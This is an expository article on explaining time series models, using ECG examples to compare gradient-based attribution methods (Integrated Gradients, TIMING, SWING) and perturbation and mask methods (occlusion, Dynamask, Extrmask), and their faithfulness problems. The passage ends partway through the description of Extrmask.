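# Interpretability of time series models: explaining time segments, sensor channels and frequencies

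## Time series, the models that read them, and what counts as an explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the pressure in a pump or a shop's weekly sales. Machine-learning models classify these sequences, forecast their next values and flag anomalies. Many of these models are neural networks with so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why a given input led to a given output. Interpretability researchers try to recover that reason, but they came to time series rather late. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, found that the yearly number of papers on the subject began to climb significantly only in 2019. Many of the tools were adapted from image recognition and are poorly suited to time series.

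### A heartbeat as a table of numbers

Most practical problems involve several quantities at once. A multivariate time series is a table with one row for each time step and one column for each measured quantity, or channel. The entry $x_{t,c}$ is the value of channel $c$ at time step $t$.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages that the heart produces, using electrodes on the skin. Each lead is the difference between two voltages and views the heart from a different angle. Lead I compares the left arm with the right arm, lead II compares the left leg with the right arm, and lead V1 compares a spot on the chest, just right of the breastbone, with an average of the limbs. A clinical recording usually has twelve leads and lasts ten seconds. LUDB, a public ECG collection, has 500 samples per second for each lead, according to *ECG Segmentation by Neural Networks* (2018). At 75 beats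 per minute, a beat lasts 0.8 seconds, so one beat on three leads makes a table of 400 rows and 3 columns, or 1,200 numbers, while the full twelve-lead recording has 60,000.

A cardiologist sees named shapes in this table. The small P wave comes from the atria as they activate, the sharp QRS complex from the ventricles as they activate, and the T wave from the ventricles as they recover. A normal QRS complex lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds, or 40 to 50 rows. For *LUDB*, Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2018) had cardiologists mark the boundaries of all three by hand, separately in each lead, on recordings from 200 people. Testers can compare these marks with the parts of a recording that an explanation highlights.

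### Tasks and model families

A classifier assigns the whole series to a category, such as a diagnosis. A regression model returns a number, such as the patient's age. A forecaster predicts the next values in the series, and an anomaly detector flags unusual stretches. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, describe a common way to build an anomaly detector, which is to train a model to reconstruct or predict normal data and flag stretches where its error is large.

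A model's task determines which outputs need explaining. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of ECGs with five diagnostic classes. One recording can have several diagnoses, so the counts in *ECG-image-database*, a later dataset that draws on this collection, add up to 27,765 class labels for 21,799 recordings. A classifier for the collection therefore returns five scores per recording, and each score has its own explanation. The QRS complex may raise the score for hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) without changing the score for a heart attack. A forecaster returns a series of future values, each of which can depend on a different part of the past.

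Most of this work uses three families of neural network. A convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis and responds wherever a local pattern matches one of them. A recurrent network processes the rows in order and updates a running summary, called its hidden state, at each row. A transformer divides the series into pieces called tokens and, for each token, computes a weighted mix of all the tokens. The weights, called attention weights, depend on the input. More recent state-space models such as Mamba also maintain a running state but handle long sequences efficiently.

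The mix of models is shifting quickly. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) counted 54 new algorithms for classifying multivariate series in peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that cite the field's standard archive. Sixteen were transformers, twelve were foundation models and one was recurrent. Most of the foundation models are first trained on a large body of data and then used for several tasks. In forecasting, such a model can continue a series it was not trained on, without any retraining.

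Attention weights show which tokens a model mixed into which, so what they can explain depends on what a token is. A token may be a single time point, a patch of neighbouring points or the whole history of one variable (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). The heartbeat could be split into 400 tokens, one per time point, or 25 patches of 16 rows in each lead, or three tokens, one per lead. With three tokens, the weights contain no information about time. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights reflect the reasons for a model's output at all, as Pagliaro and Anzalone note.

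### Attribution, baseline, completeness, faithfulness

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the model's output. At the finest level of detail, each cell of the table gets a score $a_{t,c}$, so the heartbeat gets 1,200 scores. A saliency map is a heatmap of these scores over the input.

"Contributed" only means something by comparison with an input in which the part is absent. The reference values that stand for "no information", or that replace a removed part, are the baseline, $\hat{x}$. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, use a signal of zeros. Some methods guarantee that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline:

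$$\sum_{t,c} a_{t,c} = f(x) - f(\hat{x})$$

This property is called completeness. Suppose a classifier gives the heartbeat a hypertrophy score of 2.0 and a flat line a score of −0.5. A complete method distributes the 2.5-point difference across the input, and if the rows of the QRS complex receive 1.5 points, they account for 60 percent of it. These shares are convenient, but completeness does little to show that they are correct, because a method that assigned all 2.5 points to the first row of lead I would also be complete.

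Faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, matters more. A common test removes the highly scored parts and measures how far the output moves. But removing part of a heartbeat means writing other numbers in its place, and a beat with a flat line where the spike should be is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training. The change in output is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state, and that the choice of filler often dominates the explanation.

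In an ECG, the ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally flat, and a raised one can be a sign of a heart attack. Replacing a raised ST segment with a flat line therefore gives the recording a healthy segment rather than removing the segment. This may be a good comparison for explaining why the model chose "heart attack" over "normal", but the attribution then measures how far the segment departs from a healthy one, and a different filler would measure something else.

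Faithfulness is also separate from clarity. A map can be faithful even if nobody understands it, and a map that highlights exactly what a cardiologist would look at can misrepresent a model that relied on electrical noise. Only experiments with human readers can show whether a map is clear.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they analyse the model after training and leave it unchanged. Some only query the model, so they work on any classifier. Others need access to its internals. For example, Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, relies on gradients and can therefore explain only differentiable models such as convolutional networks.

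The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. The simplest example is the vector autoregression, a linear forecaster that economists have used for four decades. It predicts each channel as a weighted sum of the recent values of all channels, so with $p$ channels and $L$ past steps it has $p^2L$ weights. Three leads and ten past steps give 90 weights, each with a definite meaning, such as the weight of lead II four steps ago in the forecast for V1. Chen and Wang warn that even in these models, changing a variable that helps predict another need not change the other. They also observe that the established tools for hypothesis testing and structural analysis in such models do not carry over directly to many modern forecasters.

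*XEM* (2020), a classifier for multivariate series, scores windows of the series separately and takes its label from the window with the highest class probability, which it can then show to the user. In one worked example, the third window gave class 1 a probability of 0.95 and so decided the label. This explanation is faithful by design, because the window determined the label. It does not show why the ensemble of models gave that window such a high score. Theissler and colleagues relay a related caution that a model specialists call intrinsically interpretable may still be opaque to its users.

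Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the diagnosis for one patient's heartbeat, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on any input. Saliency maps and the windows that XEM shows are local. Because it is impractical to inspect thousands of maps one by one, *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) computes attributions for an entire dataset and projects them onto a plane, where an analyst can look for trends in the model's behaviour and for its decision boundaries.

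### Why methods made for images carry over badly

The table of time steps by channels looks like a small grey-scale picture. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series* (2023) describes a category of methods that apply image explainers to windows of a series as if they were images.

Explanations of time series are hard to judge partly because many readers can't interpret the series itself. Theissler and colleagues give the contrasting example of an image labeled "rooster", where anyone can see that a saliency map highlighting the comb makes sense. A time series often means nothing to a person without domain knowledge, with or without a heatmap. Even a cardiologist learns little from a map of single samples. Menadjiev and colleagues show a real heartbeat in which two samples have the same value, +1.04, but belong to different regions of the beat. A report that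 sample 137 was important gives the sample's location but no medical information.

Time series also differ from pictures because signals from different sources add together. In a photograph, the nearer object hides the one behind it, so a pixel carries information about a single object. Kechris and colleagues work with a wearable heart-rate sensor in which every sample mixes the pulse with interference, so highlighting a sample cannot show which of the two the model used.

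A time series table also differs from an image in its axes. The rows and columns of an image both represent spatial position, so shuffling either one destroys the picture. In the heartbeat table, rows are time steps and columns are leads. Shuffling the rows destroys the beat, but swapping the columns for lead I and V1 changes nothing of substance. An explainer that smooths its scores over small square patches, which is sensible for photographs, would blur together leads that are adjacent only because of the order in which they were stored.

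Neighbouring rows, by contrast, resemble each other closely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2025) lists this autocorrelation, along with seasonality and abrupt changes of regime, among features that can make standard explanation methods unreliable. At 500 samples per second, each voltage is close to the one before it. Removing one sample may barely affect the model's output, so a method that removes samples one at a time can give every sample in the decisive spike a score near zero.

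These problems also appear in experiments. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) reports tests of saliency methods on artificial tables of time steps and channels, where the locations of the informative cells were known. The models classified more than 95 percent of cases correctly, yet most combinations of model and method failed to identify importance over time. On one dataset, the methods found the right time steps but could not tell which channels mattered at those steps. An accurate model may rely on only some of the informative cells, but that alone is unlikely to explain failures this widespread.

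The evidence in a time series often spans many cells. It can be a shape, such as a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds (60 rows), which suggests a fault in the heart's conduction system. It can be a rate. More than 100 beats a minute is fast for a resting adult, and measuring this depends on the spacing of the spikes, including the quiet stretches between them. It can be a trend, such as a machine bearing that warms slowly over weeks. It can also be a relation between channels. When the QRS complex points up in lead I and down in lead II, the heart's electrical axis leans abnormally to the left, which neither lead would establish by itself. *CoLaX* (2026) reports that as models have grown, the field has moved away from scores for single points and towards explanations in terms of subsequences or dynamical patterns.

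### When, which sensor, which rhythm, which typical pattern

An explanation of a time series model can answer four questions, and a good answer to one may leave the others open.

Scores for time segments show when the important part of the signal occurs, which for the heartbeat might be the QRS complex and not the T wave. Scores for channels show which sensors mattered, so a clinician can learn, for instance, that the diagnosis rested on V1 and hardly at all on lead I. A map over the full table seems to cover both, but the 2020 benchmark gives reason to distrust what it shows about channels even where it is right about time.

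To explain which rhythms a model relied on, the explainer rewrites the series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, usually with the Fourier transform, and scores each frequency. In an ECG, the parts of the beat differ in frequency to some degree. *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* places the normal P wave below 10 to 15 hertz (cycles per second) and most of the QRS complex between 10 and 50. The length of the input limits which frequencies the explainer can score. The waves that make up a 0.8-second window are 1.25 hertz apart, and a pulse of 75 beats per minute is itself 1.25 hertz, so testing whether the model relied on heart rate requires a recording longer than one beat. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a survey of explanation software, sorts its entries partly by representation, with separate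 categories for time, frequency and combinations of the two.

To answer the last question, which typical pattern the beat resembles, an explanation shows a typical beat, or a short stretch of one, next to the patient's and gives the resemblance as the reason for the label. A cardiologist then sees a whole shape rather than the scattered samples of a saliency map, but still has to work out whether the resemblance depends on the shape's height, its width, or a feature that no textbook names.

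## Scoring time points with gradients

A neural network is differentiable, so the way to score the cells of the table with the least computation is to take derivatives. The gradient for one cell, $\partial f/\partial x_{t,c}$, is the rate at which the output changes when that cell changes slightly and every other cell stays fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives all 1,200 scores for the three-lead heartbeat in a single run. If the peak of the QRS complex in V1 scores 0.8 per millivolt, raising that sample by 0.1 millivolts raises the hypertrophy score by about 0.08. Researchers began scoring inputs this way around 2010.

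A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this limitation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, yet the gradient is zero. The output of a classifier that is already certain of hypertrophy can be flat in the same way, so the spike that decided the diagnosis scores close to zero because making it slightly taller would change almost nothing. Plain gradients therefore fail a requirement the paper calls sensitivity, which is that if an input and its baseline differ in one cell and the outputs differ, that cell must get a nonzero score.

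### Integrated Gradients

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. It draws a straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each point of the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each cell by the distance that the cell travelled:

$$a_{t,c} = (x_{t,c} - \hat{x}_{t,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x} + \alpha(x - \hat{x}))}{\partial x_{t,c}}\, d\alpha$$

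In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires one gradient computation.

A function of two inputs shows how the method divides credit. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with input $(3, 2)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The points on the line are $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, or $2\alpha$, which averages to 1 along the line, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives a score of 3. The gradient for $x_2$ is $3\alpha$, which averages to 1.5, and multiplying by 2 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6, the output. Other choices give other answers:

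| Scoring rule for $f = x_1x_2$ at (3, 2) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Path that raises $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the baseline $(1, 1)$, the scores add up to 5 because the output at that baseline is 1, not 0. The last row also satisfies completeness, although it gives $x_1$ no credit because $x_2$ is still zero while $x_1$ rises, so the product does not change.

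Completeness therefore does not determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Later work derived the same formula from several other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the formula still rests on assumptions. The method is also implementation-invariant, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Completeness matters most to a reader of the map because, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score.

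### What the straight line does to a series

For time series the usual baseline is a table of zeros, and the formula becomes

$$a_{t,c} = x_{t,c} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\, d\alpha$$

Every point on the line is now a scaled-down copy of the same series. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the heartbeat has its P wave, QRS complex and T wave in their usual places, each at 30 percent of its height. The method never computes a gradient on a beat that has a QRS complex but no T wave. If the classifier responds to the interval between the two, as it might for a disorder of the heart's recovery, no point on the line disrupts that interval. In the two-input example, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$ stays at 3 to 2 along the line, and the method never measures how much $x_1$ contributes while $x_2$ stays at 2.

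The shrunken series may also be out of distribution. A QRS complex of 1 millivolt becomes one of 0.3 millivolts, and an ECG with QRS complexes below half a millivolt in all the limb leads is a clinical finding that can point to fluid around the heart. Some of the averaged gradients therefore describe how the network treats a different and possibly sick patient, or a signal unlike any in its training data. A more realistic baseline does not remove this problem because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, the line between two physically possible states of a system can pass through states with no physical meaning.

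A zero baseline also gives a score of exactly zero to any cell whose value is zero, however the network uses that cell. This happens because the cell's value doesn't change between the baseline and the input. On an ECG, a normal ST segment lies near zero millivolts. If a classifier calls a recording healthy because that segment is flat, the map leaves the segment nearly blank.

Random noise is an alternative to a zero baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from brain recordings, computed maps for 4,000 test samples with a zero baseline and again with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. The noise keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its temporal patterns, so the scores measure departure from a patternless signal rather than from a zero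 signal.

### TIMING: holding parts of the series still

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) keeps the zero baseline of integrated gradients but changes the path from the baseline to the input. It leaves random segments of the series at their original values and scales down only the rest.

It starts from a mask $M$, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the input. Cells marked 1 shrink and cells marked 0 keep their values, so a point on the new path is

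$$z(\alpha, M) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies tables cell by cell. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original series with holes in it. The method then integrates as before, but only for the cells that shrink:

$$a_{t,c}(M) = x_{t,c}\, M_{t,c} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(z(\alpha, M))}{\partial x_{t,c}}\, d\alpha$$

Each mask gives a cell only one arbitrary set of surroundings, so the cell's final score is the average over many random masks in which that cell shrinks.

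In the two-input example, $x_1$ scores 3 when both inputs shrink, as in plain Integrated Gradients. When $x_2$ stays at 2, the gradient for $x_1$ is 2 along the entire path, so $x_1$ scores 6. That is the whole output, because the product is zero without $x_1$. If the two cases are equally likely, $x_1$ averages 4.5, and by the same reasoning so does $x_2$.

Masks that pick single cells at random would leave isolated samples, so TIMING holds whole segments fixed at their true values. Each segment lies in one channel and has a random start and length. For intensive-care records of 48 hourly rows and 32 channels, Jang and colleagues drew 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, which on average leaves more than half of the table unchanged. The longest segments preserve one channel, such as a laboratory measurement, for the entire stay. Capping the segments at 10 hours gave slightly worse results.

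Done literally, this is expensive. With 50 points on the path and 100 masks, it needs 5,000 gradient computations for a single explanation. Jang and colleagues prove that, as long as the gradients are bounded, the average over masks and the integral over the path can trade places. It is then enough to draw one fresh mask at each point of the path. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Shrink the whole series to the current level $\alpha$.
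2. Draw random segments and restore them to their original values.
3. Compute one gradient, set it to zero in the restored cells, and add it to a running total.
4. After the last level, divide each cell's total by the number of levels at which the cell was shrinking, and multiply by the cell's value.

The 5,000 computations become 50, at the price of a noisier estimate, and an explanation takes 0.04 seconds.

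TIMING has implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradients. It also satisfies sensitivity, which covers only the case where the input and baseline differ in one cell. It does not satisfy completeness. In the example, the scores add up to 9 while the output changes by 6, because each input gets full credit in the cases where the other is held fixed. A clinician can still use the map to rank stretches of a heartbeat, but cannot read a score as a share of the difference in output between that beat and a flat line.

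It is less clear how far the masks solve the out-of-distribution problem. The points on the path are closer to the real series than before because much of it stays unchanged. But a full-height QRS complex can now end abruptly in a T wave at a tenth of its normal size, a jump that no heart produces. Jang and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores for their method than for Integrated Gradients on six real-world datasets. In their ablation on the intensive-care records, about half of the improvement came from masking single cells and the other half from using segments.

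### Evidence for and evidence against

All the scores so far have a sign. It is positive if the cell, compared with its baseline, raised the output for the chosen class, and negative if it lowered the output. Many explainers built for time series before TIMING returned only magnitudes.

A network might give an intensive-care patient a 70 percent chance of survival, with a map that highlights blood pressure and lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. If the map is unsigned, the reader cannot tell whether lactate raised or lowered the predicted chance of survival, and it would need treatment only if it lowered it. *DeltaSHAP*, which presents a method for monitoring patients, therefore lists direction as well as magnitude among the requirements for clinical use.

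Signed scores, unlike unsigned ones, also let us check whether masking the most negative time points raises the output for the predicted class, as it should. *TimeSliver* (2026) describes a classifier that returns separate positive and negative scores for each time point, and tests it this way by masking the 2 percent and then the 5 percent of points with the strongest negative scores.

Positive and negative scores cancel when they are added together. If the upstroke of a spike scores +0.9 and the downstroke −0.8, the segment's net score is 0.1, which makes it look irrelevant, while its absolute scores sum to 1.7. The net score is the segment's net effect on the output, and the absolute sum shows how strongly the network reacted to its parts. A map that shows only one of them should be labeled to show which.

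Researchers also disagree about how to handle negative measurements. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the cell's value, which is never negative for pixels but often is for voltages. *Right on Time* (2024) treats the resulting change of sign as an error and multiplies by the absolute value instead. Suppose an upside-down T wave of −0.3 millivolts raises the model's output for a heart attack, and a deeper one would raise it further. The gradient and the value are both negative, so the score is positive, which correctly marks the wave as evidence for the diagnosis. With the absolute value, the score is negative. It is still useful because it shows which way to move the voltage to raise the output, but it no longer shows whether the wave supports the diagnosis, and the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

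### When overlapping windows disagree

Monitoring systems rerun the model on the most recent window whenever a new row arrives. Successive windows share nearly all of their rows, so a user would expect their saliency maps to highlight roughly the same moments.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether scores stay consistent when the informative part of an input moves. They took short single-channel series from five public datasets, placed each one at the top, middle or bottom of a larger table and filled the remaining cells with random noise. Only the position of the informative part differed between the three versions, as it would when a window slides along. They then ranked the informative cells by score in each version and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical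 orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. With Integrated Gradients, the average $\tau$ ranged across datasets from 0.05 to 0.19 for a convolutional network and from 0.03 to 0.32 for a transformer, so the rankings were at most weakly related. Two methods that remove or shuffle inputs did no better on most of these networks.

The LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, looked like the exception, with values from 0.77 to 0.95. Balestra and colleagues trace this to the network's reliance on the last time steps. The explainers gave late rows high scores wherever the informative part was, which produced similar rankings across windows. Agreement between maps is therefore a poor sign of quality by itself. Low agreement in this experiment is also limited evidence of poor quality, because real windows are surrounded by real data instead of noise.

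Some disagreement is legitimate, because the model's output changes from window to window and the maps should follow it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, separate the parts. For any complete and linear method with a fixed baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, the change in output between two overlapping windows equals

- the scores of the newly arrived rows,
- plus the change in the scores of the rows that both windows contain,
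- minus the old scores of the rows that dropped out.

Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises by 20 points when the window moves forward. The new row may add 12 points and the loss of the dropped row may subtract 2, while the shared rows contribute 10 more points in total because their positions in the window shifted and the new row changed their context. The maps for the two windows may therefore both be right even though they differ on the shared rows, and that difference accounts for part of the rise.

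Clinicians often want to know why a prediction changed. In one illustration by Kim and colleagues, the risk of sepsis climbs from 10 to 90 percent and then falls to 70. An ordinary map of the last prediction still highlights whatever made the risk high, although the doctor wants to know why it fell. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports a related problem. Its maps for consecutive time steps during a patient's circulatory failure did not carry over contributions from earlier steps, which made it hard to trace how the warning signs developed.

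Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, adapts Integrated Gradients to explain the change between two predictions directly. It uses the preceding window as the baseline instead of zeros, so with hourly data the path runs between each reading and the reading one hour earlier. When the predictions are further apart in time, the path passes through all the real windows between them. SWING uses two baselines, the windows just before each prediction. From each baseline, it integrates to the windows for both predictions and subtracts one result from the other, then averages the differences across the two baselines. The baseline's output cancels in the subtraction, so the scores add up to the change in the model's output.

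In the original tests on two sets of hospital records, SWING did better than 14 other methods on most measures. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, reimplemented it for a detector of data-centre faults and did not find it superior to the alternatives on 50 time steps taken from simulated temperature faults. It was also slower, at 59 milliseconds per map against 13 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. They had not checked their version against the original code, and the data were synthetic, so the result mostly shows that the advantage in the hospital data may not carry over to other settings. To save time, their system computes a new map only when the fault score or the inputs move unusually, or when the last map is too old. For the temperature detector, that was 8 percent of the time steps. Between updates, the screen shows the old map, labelled as such,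 so the display is steady but does not explain the current change.

Averaging is a more direct way to steady the maps. Each reading stays in the input for as many predictions as the window has rows, and in part of their evaluation Kim and colleagues average a reading's scores over the predictions around it. This average uses predictions made after the reading, so it suits a review of the case better than an alarm. Scores can also be smoothed within a single map. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) smooths them over neighbouring time steps and finds that wider smoothing gives steadier maps with less detail in time. It uses a width of two as a compromise. Neither kind of averaging corrects a wrong score, and both hide real changes in what the network relies on from one hour to the next.

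Changing how a network is trained can reduce the noise in its gradients. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, computed the gradient for each training example, replaced the cells with the smallest gradients by random values, and penalised the network if its output for the altered series differed from its output for the original. The network learned to ignore cells that it hardly used, and their gradients shrank. On ten synthetic datasets with known informative cells, this made a convolutional network's maps more precise for every gradient method they tried, while a transformer's maps mostly got slightly worse. It also let an LSTM's maps find informative cells anywhere in the series, whereas after ordinary training they did so reliably only when the cells came late.

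The procedure doubles the memory needed for training, and on an image dataset it took more than three times as long. Ismail and colleagues measured whether maps highlighted the right cells but did not compare overlapping windows, so the procedure's effect on the disagreement that Balestra and colleagues measured is unknown. The procedure also produces a new network, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants to explain the one it already uses.

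## Masking the series and changing it until the prediction flips

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the network, which a hospital that buys its classifier from a vendor may not have. Occlusion only requires sending in a recording and reading the result. It replaces a stretch of the series, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. For example, if replacing the 45 rows of the QRS complex in V1 with zeros lowers the hypertrophy score from 2.0 to 0.6, that stretch gets an importance score of 1.4. Covering the three-lead heartbeat with non-overlapping 20-row windows, one lead at a time, takes 60 runs.

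*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) applies this kind of test to a recurrent network that reads 48 hours of intensive-care records and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Masking the early hours had little effect, but masking the last 12 hours turned every prediction of death into one of survival. The network evidently depends on recent readings, but the values used to fill the masked hours may also have contributed, since replacing the last 12 hours with averages would make the record look like that of a patient who has recovered.

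### What to put in the gap

The model responds to the numbers in the gap as well as to the loss of the old ones. The four usual fillers for a QRS complex produce four different recordings:

| Filler | Resulting heartbeat | How the filler can move the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | P wave, flat line, T wave | No heart recovers without first activating, so the beat is out of distribution |
| Mean of the lead | The same gap, slightly off the zero line | Adds a small jump at each edge |
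| Random noise | Jagged voltages between P and T | Resembles muscle tremor or a loose electrode |
| Blur | A lower, wider complex | A wide complex is itself a sign of disease |

The last row is easy to check. Blurring a bell-shaped complex that lasts 90 milliseconds with a Gaussian of standard deviation 20 milliseconds makes it about 135 milliseconds wide and two-thirds as tall. That width is above the 120 milliseconds at which a cardiologist suspects a conduction fault.

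Masking an irrelevant part of a series can also change the prediction. Enguehard illustrates this with a series that has regular small spikes and a larger one at the end, where only the last could plausibly matter. Averaging or blurring away a small spike breaks the rhythm, which may change the output. In a ten-second ECG with beats 0.8 seconds apart, flattening one beat leaves a 1.6-second gap that looks like a skipped beat.

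A filler can also remove too little. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, point out that a blurred stretch can stay so close to the original that it still reveals the class. The output then does not change, so decisive evidence looks unimportant.

Measures of how realistic a filler is can disagree, so they don't settle which one to use. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, computed the distance between filled-in series and real ones on synthetic data. On the FreqShapes dataset, series filled with noise were about twice as far from the real ones as series filled with zeros by KL divergence (0.29 against 0.14), but only about a third as far by maximum mean discrepancy (0.024 against 0.077).

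### Learning the mask

Sliding a window tests one stretch at a time. A learned mask scores all the cells together. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced the version on which most later work builds, Dynamask. It gives each cell of the table a value $m_{t,c}$ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the method blurs that cell:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,c} = \frac{\sum_{t'} x_{t',c}\; g(t-t')}{\sum_{t'} g(t-t')}, \qquad g(s) = e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\max}(1 - m_{t,c})$$

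At $m = 1$ the blur has no width and the cell keeps its value. At $m = 0$ the cell becomes a weighted average of its neighbours in time, within the same channel. Dynamask searches for a mask that blurs most of the table while the output barely moves, by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$L(M) = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda_a \,\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,c} |m_{t+1,c} - m_{t,c}|$$

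The first term is the prediction error, meaning the difference between the outputs for the blurred and the original series.

The second penalty controls the size of the mask. It sorts all mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with a target $r_a$, in which a chosen fraction $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest zeros. For the 1,200-cell heartbeat and $a = 0.1$, the target is 1,080 zeros followed by 120 ones. The penalty is zero only when exactly 120 cells are fully visible and all others are fully blurred.

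The third term encourages smoothness by penalizing every jump over time. An unbroken run of 45 visible cells adds 2 to the penalty, for one jump up and one down, while 45 isolated cells add 90.

The search starts with every mask value at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 gradient steps. The weight $\lambda_a$ grows a thousandfold during these steps, so the search first finds the influential cells and then pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. A user who does not know the right size can fit masks for many values of $a$ and keep the smallest mask whose error stays under a threshold. Dynamask needs the model's gradients, so it does not work on a model that the user can only query. It is also slow. On a dataset of brain recordings, Zheng and colleagues found that it took 24 times as long as Integrated Gradients.

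The explanation depends on the width of the blur. In two synthetic tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar set $\sigma_{\max}$ to one time step. On an ECG with 500 samples per second, that is 2 milliseconds, and a blur that narrow leaves a QRS complex almost intact. The mask could then blur the complex with almost no effect on the prediction, and the complex would appear unimportant in the map.

Another of their tests used series with three channels, only one of which determined the label at each moment, so a third of the cells mattered. Dynamask marked 32 percent of the cells as important and Integrated Gradients marked 87 percent. Dynamask also had higher precision, the share of highlighted cells that are informative, at 0.88 against 0.56 averaged over all thresholds. Integrated Gradients had higher recall, the share of informative cells that are highlighted, at 0.78 against 0.70. Both rankings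 reversed when Enguehard repeated the experiment. Integrated Gradients then had higher precision, at 0.92 against 0.71, and Dynamask had higher recall, at 0.76 against 0.45. Enguehard attributes such differences to issues in the original code.

Learned masks seem steadier than gradient maps when a monitoring model runs hour after hour. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* reports that scores from Dynamask and its successor Extrmask vary much less across time steps and rise as organ failure approaches. However, like many explainers before TIMING, both methods return only magnitudes, so they don't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

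### Learning the filler as well

A blur draws only on nearby values, so it cannot replace a regular spike with another regular spike. Extrmask, Enguehard's method, lets a small recurrent network write the filler and trains it together with the mask:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \text{NN}(x)$$

With no further constraint, the network would learn to copy the input. The mask could then fall to zero everywhere while the output stayed perfect, and nothing would count as important. The loss therefore penalises the filler's size as well as the mask's:

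$$\lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The second term pushes the filler towards zero, so the network departs from zero only where this helps to preserve the prediction.

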